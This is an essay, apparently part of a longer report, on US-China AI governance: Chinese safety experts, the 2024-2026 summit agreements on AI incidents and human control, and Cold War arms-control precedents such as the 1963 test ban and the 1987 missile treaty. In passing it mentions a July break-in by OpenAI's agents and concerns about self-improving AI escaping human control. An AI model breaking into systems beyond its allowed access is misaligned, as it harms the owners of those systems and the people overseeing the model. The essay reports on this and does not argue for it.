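No independent campaign for an AI pause appears to operate openly in mainland China. A small one could exist without foreigners hearing of it, because censors can delete posts and organisers would have good reason to avoid attention. But Western campaigners cannot cite a Chinese equivalent of Batovrin's group.

Chinese law makes a protest movement against AI companies unlikely. A campaign group normally has to register with the authorities, often with an official body as its sponsor, and demonstrators need police permission. Since 2017, foreign non-profits have also needed a Chinese sponsor and police registration to open an office. The law forbids them to engage in political activities, and Chinese groups may not take money from foreign organisations that have neither registered nor filed for temporary work. To picket DeepSeek, a branch of PauseAI would need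 permission from officials who had little reason to grant it. The lack of protests is very weak evidence of how many Chinese people worry about AI, but it means public pressure falls mainly on American companies.

Some Chinese scientists have supported warnings that began in the West. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and that July he told the UN Security Council that AI might one day threaten human survival. Others joined the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Pugwash-like series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers that began in 2023. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

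Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, publishes English-language reports on Chinese safety research, policy and company practice. It also advises Chinese developers, but it does not organise protests.

The experts closest to the state have a formal organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It links existing institutes into a network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes and advises the government. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, find its claim to have government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Unlike the British institute, the association did not appear to be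 set up to test frontier models itself.

As a group, these experts do not advocate slowing AI development. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong shortly before December 2026. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. Xue, who chaired the session, was more cautious and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

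Chinese commentators have their own adversary argument. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Amodei wants both to slow American companies and to tighten chip controls on China, so a Chinese reader has some reason to believe Ma.

But people who oppose a slower pace can still agree on particular dangers. Gao wanted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals or exceed their design limits, and Gong wanted companies to report accidents by law. On 14 September 2026, while state media were attacking Amodei's essay, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework that described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the framework called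 for vigilance in case the technology developed beyond human control. American campaigners may therefore find more support in China for a limit on self-improving systems than for a general slowdown.

### Advisers or representatives

Yao, Xue and Fu resemble Velikhov and Sagdeev much more than Batovrin. They hold senior posts, meet foreigners with official approval and work within government policy. Their views are not evidence that the Chinese public wants restraint, so citing them is a weak reply to anyone who tells PauseAI to protest in Beijing. If the government listens to them, however, they could be a reason to doubt the premise that the rival will not stop.

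The Chinese experts' association mainly represents China abroad, which was also a large part of the Soviet Peace Committee's work. An expert who persuades foreigners that Beijing takes safety seriously may also be advising Beijing, or may only be speaking for it, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

The order of events is some evidence that Chinese scientists influenced policy. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that concern about extreme risks grew first among China's elite scientists and then reached policymakers. In July 2024 the Communist Party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". But officials may also have been responding to foreign debates or to the models themselves. The warning about self-improvement in the 2026 framework is weaker evidence, because by then the whole industry was discussing the subject.

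A decision that required the government to give something up would be more convincing. For example, it might make a company hold back a strong model because testers feared losing control of it, or give the scientists' association the power to test models before release. When regulators delayed models in 2023, they were mostly worried about political content, which the Party would have policed without Yao's advice. It would also be convincing if these experts publicly disagreed with the government on an important issue and kept their positions.

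Foreign access would be even stronger evidence of influence. Evangelista could study Soviet decisions only after the archives began to open and officials were willing to talk, and nobody can do the same in Beijing today. But Americans learned that Velikhov had influence before the archives opened, because he got them into Kazakhstan. An invitation for foreign scientists to test an unreleased Chinese model, or to install monitoring equipment in a Chinese data centre, would show that Yao and his colleagues have influence too.

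## Narrow agreements between rivals

Chinese scientists can advise their government on AI, but only the government can make promises to Washington. Since 2024 the two governments have exchanged a few promises, all much smaller than the treaty PauseAI wants. These are relevant to the premise that no agreement could bind the rival. Taken literally, that premise would be false if a rival had kept even one agreement at some disadvantage to itself, though a sceptic could reply that rivals keep only the agreements that hardly matter. The 1963 test ban gives some support to both views.

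### From Cuba to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev, and he announced the end of the crisis over Moscow radio because that was faster. Both men were more willing to negotiate after the crisis, but their talks on a test ban soon stalled over the number of inspections.

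Norman Cousins, SANE's chairman, helped to restart the test-ban talks. With Kennedy's knowledge, he visited Khrushchev on the Black Sea in April 1963. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections a year because he thought the Americans would agree to that number, but they had then asked for eight. When Cousins reported this, Kennedy remarked that he and Khrushchev were in much the same position, since hard-liners in each government treated any move towards peace as appeasement.

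In May two Democratic senators, Hubert Humphrey and Thomas Dodd, introduced a resolution in favour of banning tests in the air and under water. Three years earlier, Dodd had investigated SANE for communists. He could support this ban because it needed no inspectors.

At Cousins's suggestion, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech on 10 June at American University in Washington. Some people thought it useless to talk of peace until Soviet leaders changed their attitude. Kennedy hoped they would, but said that Americans must also "reexamine our own attitude". He announced talks in Moscow and, without waiting for a Soviet signature, promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech.

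Ten days later American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva signed an agreement to set up the hotline, a direct link between the two governments. It consisted of two teleprinter circuits, one by cable through London and Helsinki and the other by radio through Tangier, though people often picture it as a red telephone. An annex specified the equipment and how to encode the messages. The link began working on 30 August, 71 days after the signing. The two governments first used it in a crisis in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and exchanged about 20 messages in six days.

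The test ban talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and finished ten days later. Khrushchev had already agreed to leave out underground tests, so Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had only a few points to settle. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Harriman would promise only to discuss it with America's allies. The Americans gave up a proposed exemption for peaceful explosions, such as those used to dig canals, and in return got a clause that let countries withdraw.

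The treaty has five articles. It bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's own borders. Governments can still test underground within that limit and build as many weapons as they like. In the preamble they promise to keep negotiating for an end to all tests, but they set no date. A country may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

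The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for strong laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and a large and continuing programme of underground tests, which the treaty still allowed. To win votes, Kennedy had to assure Senate leaders in writing that he would carry on underground testing "vigorously and diligently".

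### What the treaty changed

The table gives the usual counts of American and Soviet tests. Other lists differ by a few.

| | In the air, in space and under water (all by the end of 1962) | Underground to the end of 1962 | Underground from 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 215 | 85 | 730 |
| **Soviet Union** | 219 | 2 | 494 |

The two countries held about 520 tests before 1963 and more than 1,200 from then on. The United States averaged about 24 a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The treaty did not slow the development of weapons, as some had hoped it would.

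The treaty did end most of the fallout, which was what most of the public had heard about. Strontium-90 in milk peaked at about the time of the treaty and then fell. But an agreement between two rivals does not restrain a third country. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the air until 1974 and China until 1980, though their tests were far fewer. Harriman had sounded out Khrushchev about restraining China's nuclear programme, without success, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

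The treaty also restricted the Soviet Union. By the end of 1962 the United States had held 85 underground tests and the Soviet Union only two, so Moscow gave up nearly the only method it knew. Soviet tests fell from 79 in 1962 to none in 1963 and nine in 1964. The Soviet Union never tested in the air again, although this meant it could no longer test its largest bombs at full power. It complied less well with the ban on leaks across borders. In January 1965 an explosion in Kazakhstan, meant to dig a reservoir, sent radioactive debris as far as Japan. Some American tests also leaked across borders, and both governments complained but stayed in the treaty.

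This refutes the claim that no agreement could bind Moscow, but it does not show that Moscow would have kept a ban on underground tests, since it might have hidden small ones. A sceptic can still hold that a rival will keep an agreement only if the other side can easily see a violation. That narrower claim supports better monitoring rather than the rejection of all restraint.

### An opening or a substitute

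People who regard the treaty as an opening can point to the steps that followed. In October 1963 both governments supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and in April 1964 they announced, in parallel, cuts in their planned production of nuclear material for weapons. They signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972. They also followed the hotline with a 1971 agreement to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects detected by their warning systems.

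The later agreements followed the treaty, but that does not prove the treaty caused them. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis may have led to both the treaty and the later agreements, and the Soviet Union was more willing to limit its missiles once it had caught up with the United States. But negotiators in the 1970s could at least point to a treaty that both sides had kept.

The case against the Partial Test Ban Treaty is that the arms race continued while the protest movement weakened. Soviet warheads increased from about 4,000 in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, and designers on both sides used underground tests to make warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. The movement could no longer warn parents about fallout in milk, and its organisers had to interest people in explosions that nobody could see and that did not pollute the air they breathed. CND cut its four-day Easter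 march to a single day in 1964. The treaty was not the only reason for the decline, because many American campaigners turned to opposing the Vietnam War.

The 1963 treaty did not displace a complete ban at the time, because the dispute over inspections and the mood of the Senate had already put one out of reach. But it made a complete ban harder to get later. By the end of the 1960s seismologists could detect tests as well as the United States had once demanded, but few people were still marching for a complete ban and the weapons laboratories had large underground programmes to defend. Negotiators finished a comprehensive treaty in 1996, 33 years after the promise in the 1963 treaty's preamble. The 1963 treaty therefore probably opened the way to agreements on other subjects but served as a substitute for a complete test ban.

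### Geneva and Lima

The American and Chinese governments agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI and met in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks. A government that values talks for the sake of the relationship may also break them off when the relationship sours, as China did with separate nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

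On 16 November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) counts it among the encouraging statements by Chinese leaders. The statement covers only the decision to launch, so either country may still use AI to watch for incoming missiles or to advise the person who decides. Bad advice from an AI could be nearly as dangerous as letting it make the decision. The United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022, so it gave up nothing. Whether China gave up anything is unknown, because its nuclear planning is secret.

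The Geneva talks did not outlast the Biden administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the American side staffed them. The channel ended because of an American election, not Chinese cheating, so Beijing also has reason to ask whether an agreement can bind its rival. The hotline, by contrast, had equipment and round-the-clock operators, and it did not depend on who was president.

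### Washington, September 2026

Official talks on AI between the US and China stopped for more than two years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls this remarkable given the pace of development and the growing number of incidents (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

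The terms came out of Xi's state visit to Washington that September. In a fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the title does not mean the talks are about systems beyond human ability. The two countries would also set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

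China's government confirmed both the channel and a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the Chinese account of the talks, cited in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

Trump told reporters the same weekend that, even with the agreement, the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He did not want to open up American work to China because America was leading. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

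The White House did not define "incident", and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas of what would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By Chan's standard, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents would probably not have led to a call.

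Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report an incident it has not heard about. Each would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to assess those incidents. Even this small agreement therefore requires some domestic regulation.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that they were to work out the details of the incident channel at that meeting. It also reports that in a speech earlier that day, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements".

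By China's account, Xi said the United States and China should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry also said Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, but it described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

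Bessent went further in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne quotes a third version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers all military decisions, but the other two cover only major actions or the launch of a major operation, so they would allow a machine to choose individual targets once an operation had begun.

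China's account does not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has said how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

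Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict his speech of the day before, since a president can object to rules made by many countries and still make an agreement with one.

| Meeting | What the American government has said | What the Chinese government has said |
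|---|---|---|
| **Lima, November 2024** | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue, with an exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | A dialogue in November and a channel for incidents |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | People must take part in military decisions that use AI (Bessent), and the two countries will set "joint guardrails" (Trump) | The two countries should keep AI under human control |

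The Commerce Department's rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of processing power. The threshold is 12 million units on the scale the government uses for export controls. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips, a tiny fraction of what a large training run needs. Exporters must keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers.

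The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also led the American side in the AI talks with China. His department wrote an exact, enforceable limit on China in the same month that he announced a shared limit, with no written text, on both militaries. The limits differ partly because making a rule alone is easier than agreeing on one with another country. The difference may also show Beijing which of the two subjects Washington takes more seriously.

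### Telling an opening from a substitute

Four tests can help to separate an agreement that is likely to lead somewhere from one that takes the place of something better:

- Is there a written text? Without one, each side can later remember a different promise.
- Can each side check that the other is keeping it?
- Does it stop a government from doing something it wanted to do?
- Does it set a date for the next step?

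For the adversary argument, it matters most whether an agreement stopped a rival from doing something it would otherwise have done. A rival that keeps a promise to do what it already planned has not shown that an agreement can bind it.

| Agreement | Written text | Means of checking | Limit on something a side wanted to do | Date for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline, 1963** | Yes, with a technical annex | Regular test messages | No | No, but it worked within 71 days |
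| **Test ban treaty, 1963** | Yes | Each side's own instruments | Yes | No |
| **Lima, 2024** | A matching point in both accounts | None | Not for the United States, unknown for China | No |
| **Washington, September 2026** | Separate accounts | None announced | No | Yes, by November 2026 |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | None for the military understanding | None | Possibly, depending on what "major" means | No |

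The test ban treaty fails only on the date, since governments took 33 years to turn its promise of a complete ban into a treaty. The hotline limited nothing, but it was useful in 1967, and the 1971 agreement on incidents built on it. An agreement can therefore be worth having without restraining either side, and opponents of restraint cannot dismiss it just because it slows nothing down. Campaigners, however, should not cite it as proof that the rival will accept restraint.

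As far as outsiders can see, none of the AI agreements has yet required China to give anything up, so they neither refute nor support the premise that no agreement could bind it. But they weaken the milder claim that Beijing will not discuss the dangers at all. In September and November it was Trump, not Xi, who warned publicly against going too far.

The agreements could also become a substitute for restraint. A president can cite "joint guardrails" to voters who want AI companies restrained, even if the guardrails have no content. The public lost interest after the 1963 treaty too, though it did get cleaner air. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping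 framework unrealistic and recommends "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap", including technical exchanges on safety testing. If they are right, the agreements have not displaced anything larger, just as the 1963 treaty did not displace a complete test ban at the time.

The incident channel is the easiest of these to judge. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working, though about as much time has passed since the September summit as the hotline took to build. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026). A short joint text that named the offices at each end and defined an incident, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1971, would meet the test of a written text. A first exchange of test messages would begin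 to meet the test of checking. Neither step would require the United States to share its technology or give up any of its lead.

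## Whether restraint had to wait for the rival to change

Opponents of restraint can admit that hostile governments sometimes keep small agreements and still argue that large ones have to wait until the rival changes. Their main example is the December 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of nuclear missiles. They say years of protest achieved little until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and made the Soviet Union a willing partner. By the same reasoning, American campaigners for restraint in AI can achieve little until China changes its policy.

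The account claims that serious restraint was impossible until the rival changed, and that protest had nothing to do with the change, in Moscow or in Washington. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, and the order of events helps to test both.

### From the zero option to the treaty

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the Pershing II and cruise missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Under this offer, known as the zero option, Moscow would have given up weapons in service in exchange for the cancellation of weapons not yet deployed, and critics suspected that the Pentagon expected a refusal. In July 1982 Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's negotiator, worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart on a walk in the woods near Geneva. Both governments rejected the compromise, which would have limited each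 side to 75 launchers in Europe and required America to give up the Pershing II.

| Date | Event | Soviet leader |
|---|---|---|
| **November 1981** | Reagan proposes the zero option | Brezhnev |
| **November 1983** | The first American missiles arrive in Britain and West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walk out | Andropov |
| **January 1984** | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech | Andropov |
| **January 1985** | The two governments agree to resume arms talks | Chernenko |
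| **August 1985** | The Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, and the United States carries on | Gorbachev |
| **October 1986** | The Reykjavik summit fails over missile defence | Gorbachev |
| **February 1987** | Gorbachev separates the missile talks from missile defence | Gorbachev |
| **December 1987** | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty | Gorbachev |

In his January 1984 speech, Reagan said the two countries had common interests, above all in avoiding war and reducing arms. He imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple sheltering from the rain and finding they had much to talk about.

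Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and promised to continue the moratorium past the end of the year if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, that nobody could verify a halt, and that America needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times anyway. The United States held more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

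At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in outline to halve their long-range weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. They also discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev would accept these cuts only as part of a package that confined work on Reagan's missile defence to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan rejected that limit. Four months later Gorbachev dropped the condition for the intermediate-range missiles.

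The resulting treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, and Americans kept a permanent post outside a Soviet missile factory.

### Strength, Soviet reform or protest

The treaty's terms support those who credit Western strength. Moscow accepted almost exactly what Reagan had proposed six years earlier, but only after NATO had missiles of its own to trade. If protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, Gorbachev would have had less reason to destroy the SS-20s. He later compared the Pershing IIs, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, to a pistol held to his country's head. Soviet negotiators also returned to the talks while American missiles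 were still arriving, and had agreed to do so under Konstantin Chernenko, who was not a reformer.

Strength alone does not explain the timing, however. Andropov and Chernenko faced the same missiles and offered little more than a return to talks. Gorbachev gave up far more, and did so after Reagan had refused to accept any limit on missile defence. The outline at Reykjavik would have let each side keep 100 intermediate-range warheads outside Europe, but in July 1987 Gorbachev gave those up too.

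The Soviet economy gave Gorbachev a reason to end the confrontation. Growth had slowed, the armed forces took perhaps 15 per cent of national output or more, and the price of oil, the main Soviet export, fell by about half in 1986. But the economy had been in trouble under his predecessors too, and scrapping these missiles saved little money. Economic weakness more easily explains why a Soviet leader might want better relations with the West than why he agreed to this treaty.

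Gorbachev's beliefs are part of the explanation. He held, as part of his "new thinking," that neither side could make itself safe by frightening the other. According to his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, he was convinced that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. A leader who believed this could give up more than twice as many missiles as his rival without feeling that he had lost.

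Historians disagree most about the role of protest when they explain where those beliefs came from and why Reagan was ready to respond to them. Diplomatic historians tend to leave the protesters out, while historians of the peace movement sometimes credit them with converting both leaders, according to Santese's *Tra pacifismo e ambientalismo* (2014), a study of the Freeze and the White House that draws on the archives of both. Santese adds that most histories of the Freeze are by people who took part in it. Lawrence Wittner, who makes some of the largest claims for the movement, was a peace activist himself.

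### Agreements without a reformer

The 1963 test ban disproves the broad version of the claim. Khrushchev had approved the Berlin Wall two years earlier and had sent missiles to Cuba the previous autumn. By July 1963 he had not changed in the way Gorbachev later did, but he had changed his position on one question and no longer insisted on a moratorium on underground tests. Kennedy had changed his own approach too. Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on missiles in 1972, less than four years after sending tanks into Czechoslovakia.

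A defender of the claim can reply that these agreements let both sides go on building weapons. Only the 1987 treaty destroyed modern missiles and put foreign inspectors at the gates of a Soviet factory, and it is hard to imagine Brezhnev agreeing to that. The narrower claim, that this kind of agreement had to wait for the Soviet Union to change, is well supported. If the same is true of China, a treaty like MIRI's, with inspections and a very low limit on training, may need a large change of policy in Beijing, though a limit that each side could check for itself, or that required it to give up little, might not.

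The testing moratorium fits neither version well. The Soviet Union had changed, had stopped testing first, and was admitting American seismologists to the area around its main test site, yet the two countries still did not agree to stop testing. A willing rival was evidently not enough, because restraint in this case depended on Washington, and Gorbachev's example did not shame the Reagan administration into following it.

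### What protest changed

Protest could have affected the American government's willingness to talk, Soviet leaders' beliefs, or the terms the two sides agreed on, and the evidence differs for each.

The case that protest influenced the government is strongest for its willingness to talk. Reagan announced the zero option the month after some 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn, and talks on long-range weapons opened 17 days after the New York rally of June 1982. That spring, as Santese describes, the White House set up an interdepartmental group to limit the Freeze's influence on public opinion and prepare a reply to its criticisms. This suggests that the White House did not think it could ignore the movement. Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser in 1983, told Wittner that officials had considered the Freeze a threat both to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election.

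Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) describes three ways such pressure could work. Protesters can persuade politicians that an issue will win or lose them votes, strengthen members of Congress who already want negotiations, and supply ideas that officials adopt for their own reasons. The fights over the MX missile illustrate the second route, since moderates in Congress could make their votes for the missile depend on a more flexible position in the arms talks.

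In October 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might go to see Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that public concern was on his mind. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, though, so it does not show that protesters gave him the idea.

Reagan's speech of January 1984 came 14 months before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev cannot have prompted it. Protest is one possible cause, but there are others. In November 1983 the Kremlin had feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack. Historians dispute how serious the alarm was, but reports of it disturbed Reagan. He was also about to run for re-election, and he believed that his military build-up now allowed him to bargain from strength. Gorbachev's largest concessions came in 1986 and 1987, when the American antinuclear movement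 was well past its peak and Reagan could not run again. Protest probably helped persuade Reagan to negotiate, but it can hardly explain those concessions.

Protest could affect Soviet beliefs by giving Gorbachev ideas and by making him less afraid of the West. Matthew Evangelista's evidence about scientists and doctors mainly concerns ideas. Bernard Lown, the American co-founder of the international physicians' group, was among those who urged Moscow to stop nuclear testing before the United States did. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, newly released from exile, told an international forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should stop tying missile cuts to limits on missile defence. Gorbachev did so two weeks later. Some of his own advisers were recommending the same thing, so nobody can say how much Sakharov's speech mattered.

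Wittner also argues that the size of the Western movement reassured Gorbachev, since governments with so many citizens marching against nuclear weapons were unlikely to start a nuclear war. This is plausible, but Chernyaev's testimony shows only that Gorbachev did not expect an attack, not why.

The same marches may have had the opposite effect on his predecessors. Between 1981 and 1983 Soviet leaders could hope that protest would stop the American missiles without any concession from Moscow, so they had little reason to accept the zero option. They left the talks only when deployment began. Protest may therefore have encouraged Reagan to make an offer and Brezhnev and Andropov to refuse it. This is the best evidence from the period for the adversary argument, but it counts mostly against demanding concessions from only one side, as many of the European marchers did.

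Both sides of the debate can claim the treaty's terms as a victory. European Nuclear Disarmament had campaigned against the SS-20s as well as the new American missiles, and the treaty removed them all. But Reagan had proposed the same result, and he achieved it by first deploying the American missiles, which the campaign had tried to prevent. The Freeze got less, because the treaty covered under 5 per cent of the two countries' warheads and did not stop them from testing, producing or deploying other nuclear weapons.

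### Beijing's reply to the calls for a slowdown

In his first essay in September 2026, Amodei proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with China in four stages. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the lowest stage as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third as a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and the highest as a full pause. Amodei based the speed limit on the SALT agreements.

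China's foreign ministry replied two days later. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest and that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI. Forbes' *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that he did not comment directly on the proposal to slow down, and he did not say whether China would do so if America did. His rebuke left open how China would respond to a formal offer from the American government.

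A commentary in the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that Amodei wanted to choke China's development and widen the gap before opening conditional talks about slowing down. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, China's commerce ministry said the essay was further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". She also cites Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing while advocating limits on chips, computing power and models to slow China down.

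The complaint has some basis. Besides asking for chip controls, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* states as a principle that democracies must lead in developing AI. Still, the state media had their own reasons to concentrate on the chip controls, since calling a proposal a trick is easier than explaining to Chinese readers why Beijing would refuse to slow down a dangerous technology.

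Chinese commentators also attacked the Americans who opposed a slowdown. Experts told the Global Times that Amodei's call to "slow down" and the Speaker's refusal of a moratorium were both meant to contain China. If Beijing believes this, American restraint will not reassure it much, because both restraint and racing look hostile.

### What reciprocity would look like

Gorbachev's moratorium provides a standard for judging China's response. It began on a stated date and stopped nuclear tests that Soviet weapons laboratories wanted to conduct. The United States could check it with its own instruments, and it would continue if the United States joined. A Chinese equivalent might be a public promise that no Chinese company would begin a training run above a certain size for six months, with an offer to extend the pause if American companies did the same.

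Nothing like this has happened. Xi has called for human control of AI several times, including at the White House on 24 September, when Trump was resisting curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. He did so again in Shenzhen in November. In Shanghai in July, he had argued for spreading AI more widely. According to The Daily Jagran, he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Xi apparently wants both human control of AI and faster development.

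Chinese officials have used the phrase "human control" broadly enough to cover proposed export controls. The commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they would ban or restrict. The commerce ministry said one aim was "ensuring that AI remains under human control". KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the list could include models with two trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

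The draft could hurt Chinese companies, which have won users abroad by letting anyone download their models. But it is closer to the American chip controls than to Gorbachev's moratorium, because it would limit who gets the technology, not how powerful it becomes. A company could still train a model ten times larger and keep it in China.

The United States has not given Beijing much to reciprocate since September either. Trump told Fox News during the week of the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both favoured safety rules and would work on "reasonable" ones, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. But his government has not offered to slow American companies, and Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cannot make that offer on its behalf. Nobody yet knows how China would respond to one.

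### Asking for restraint while holding the lead

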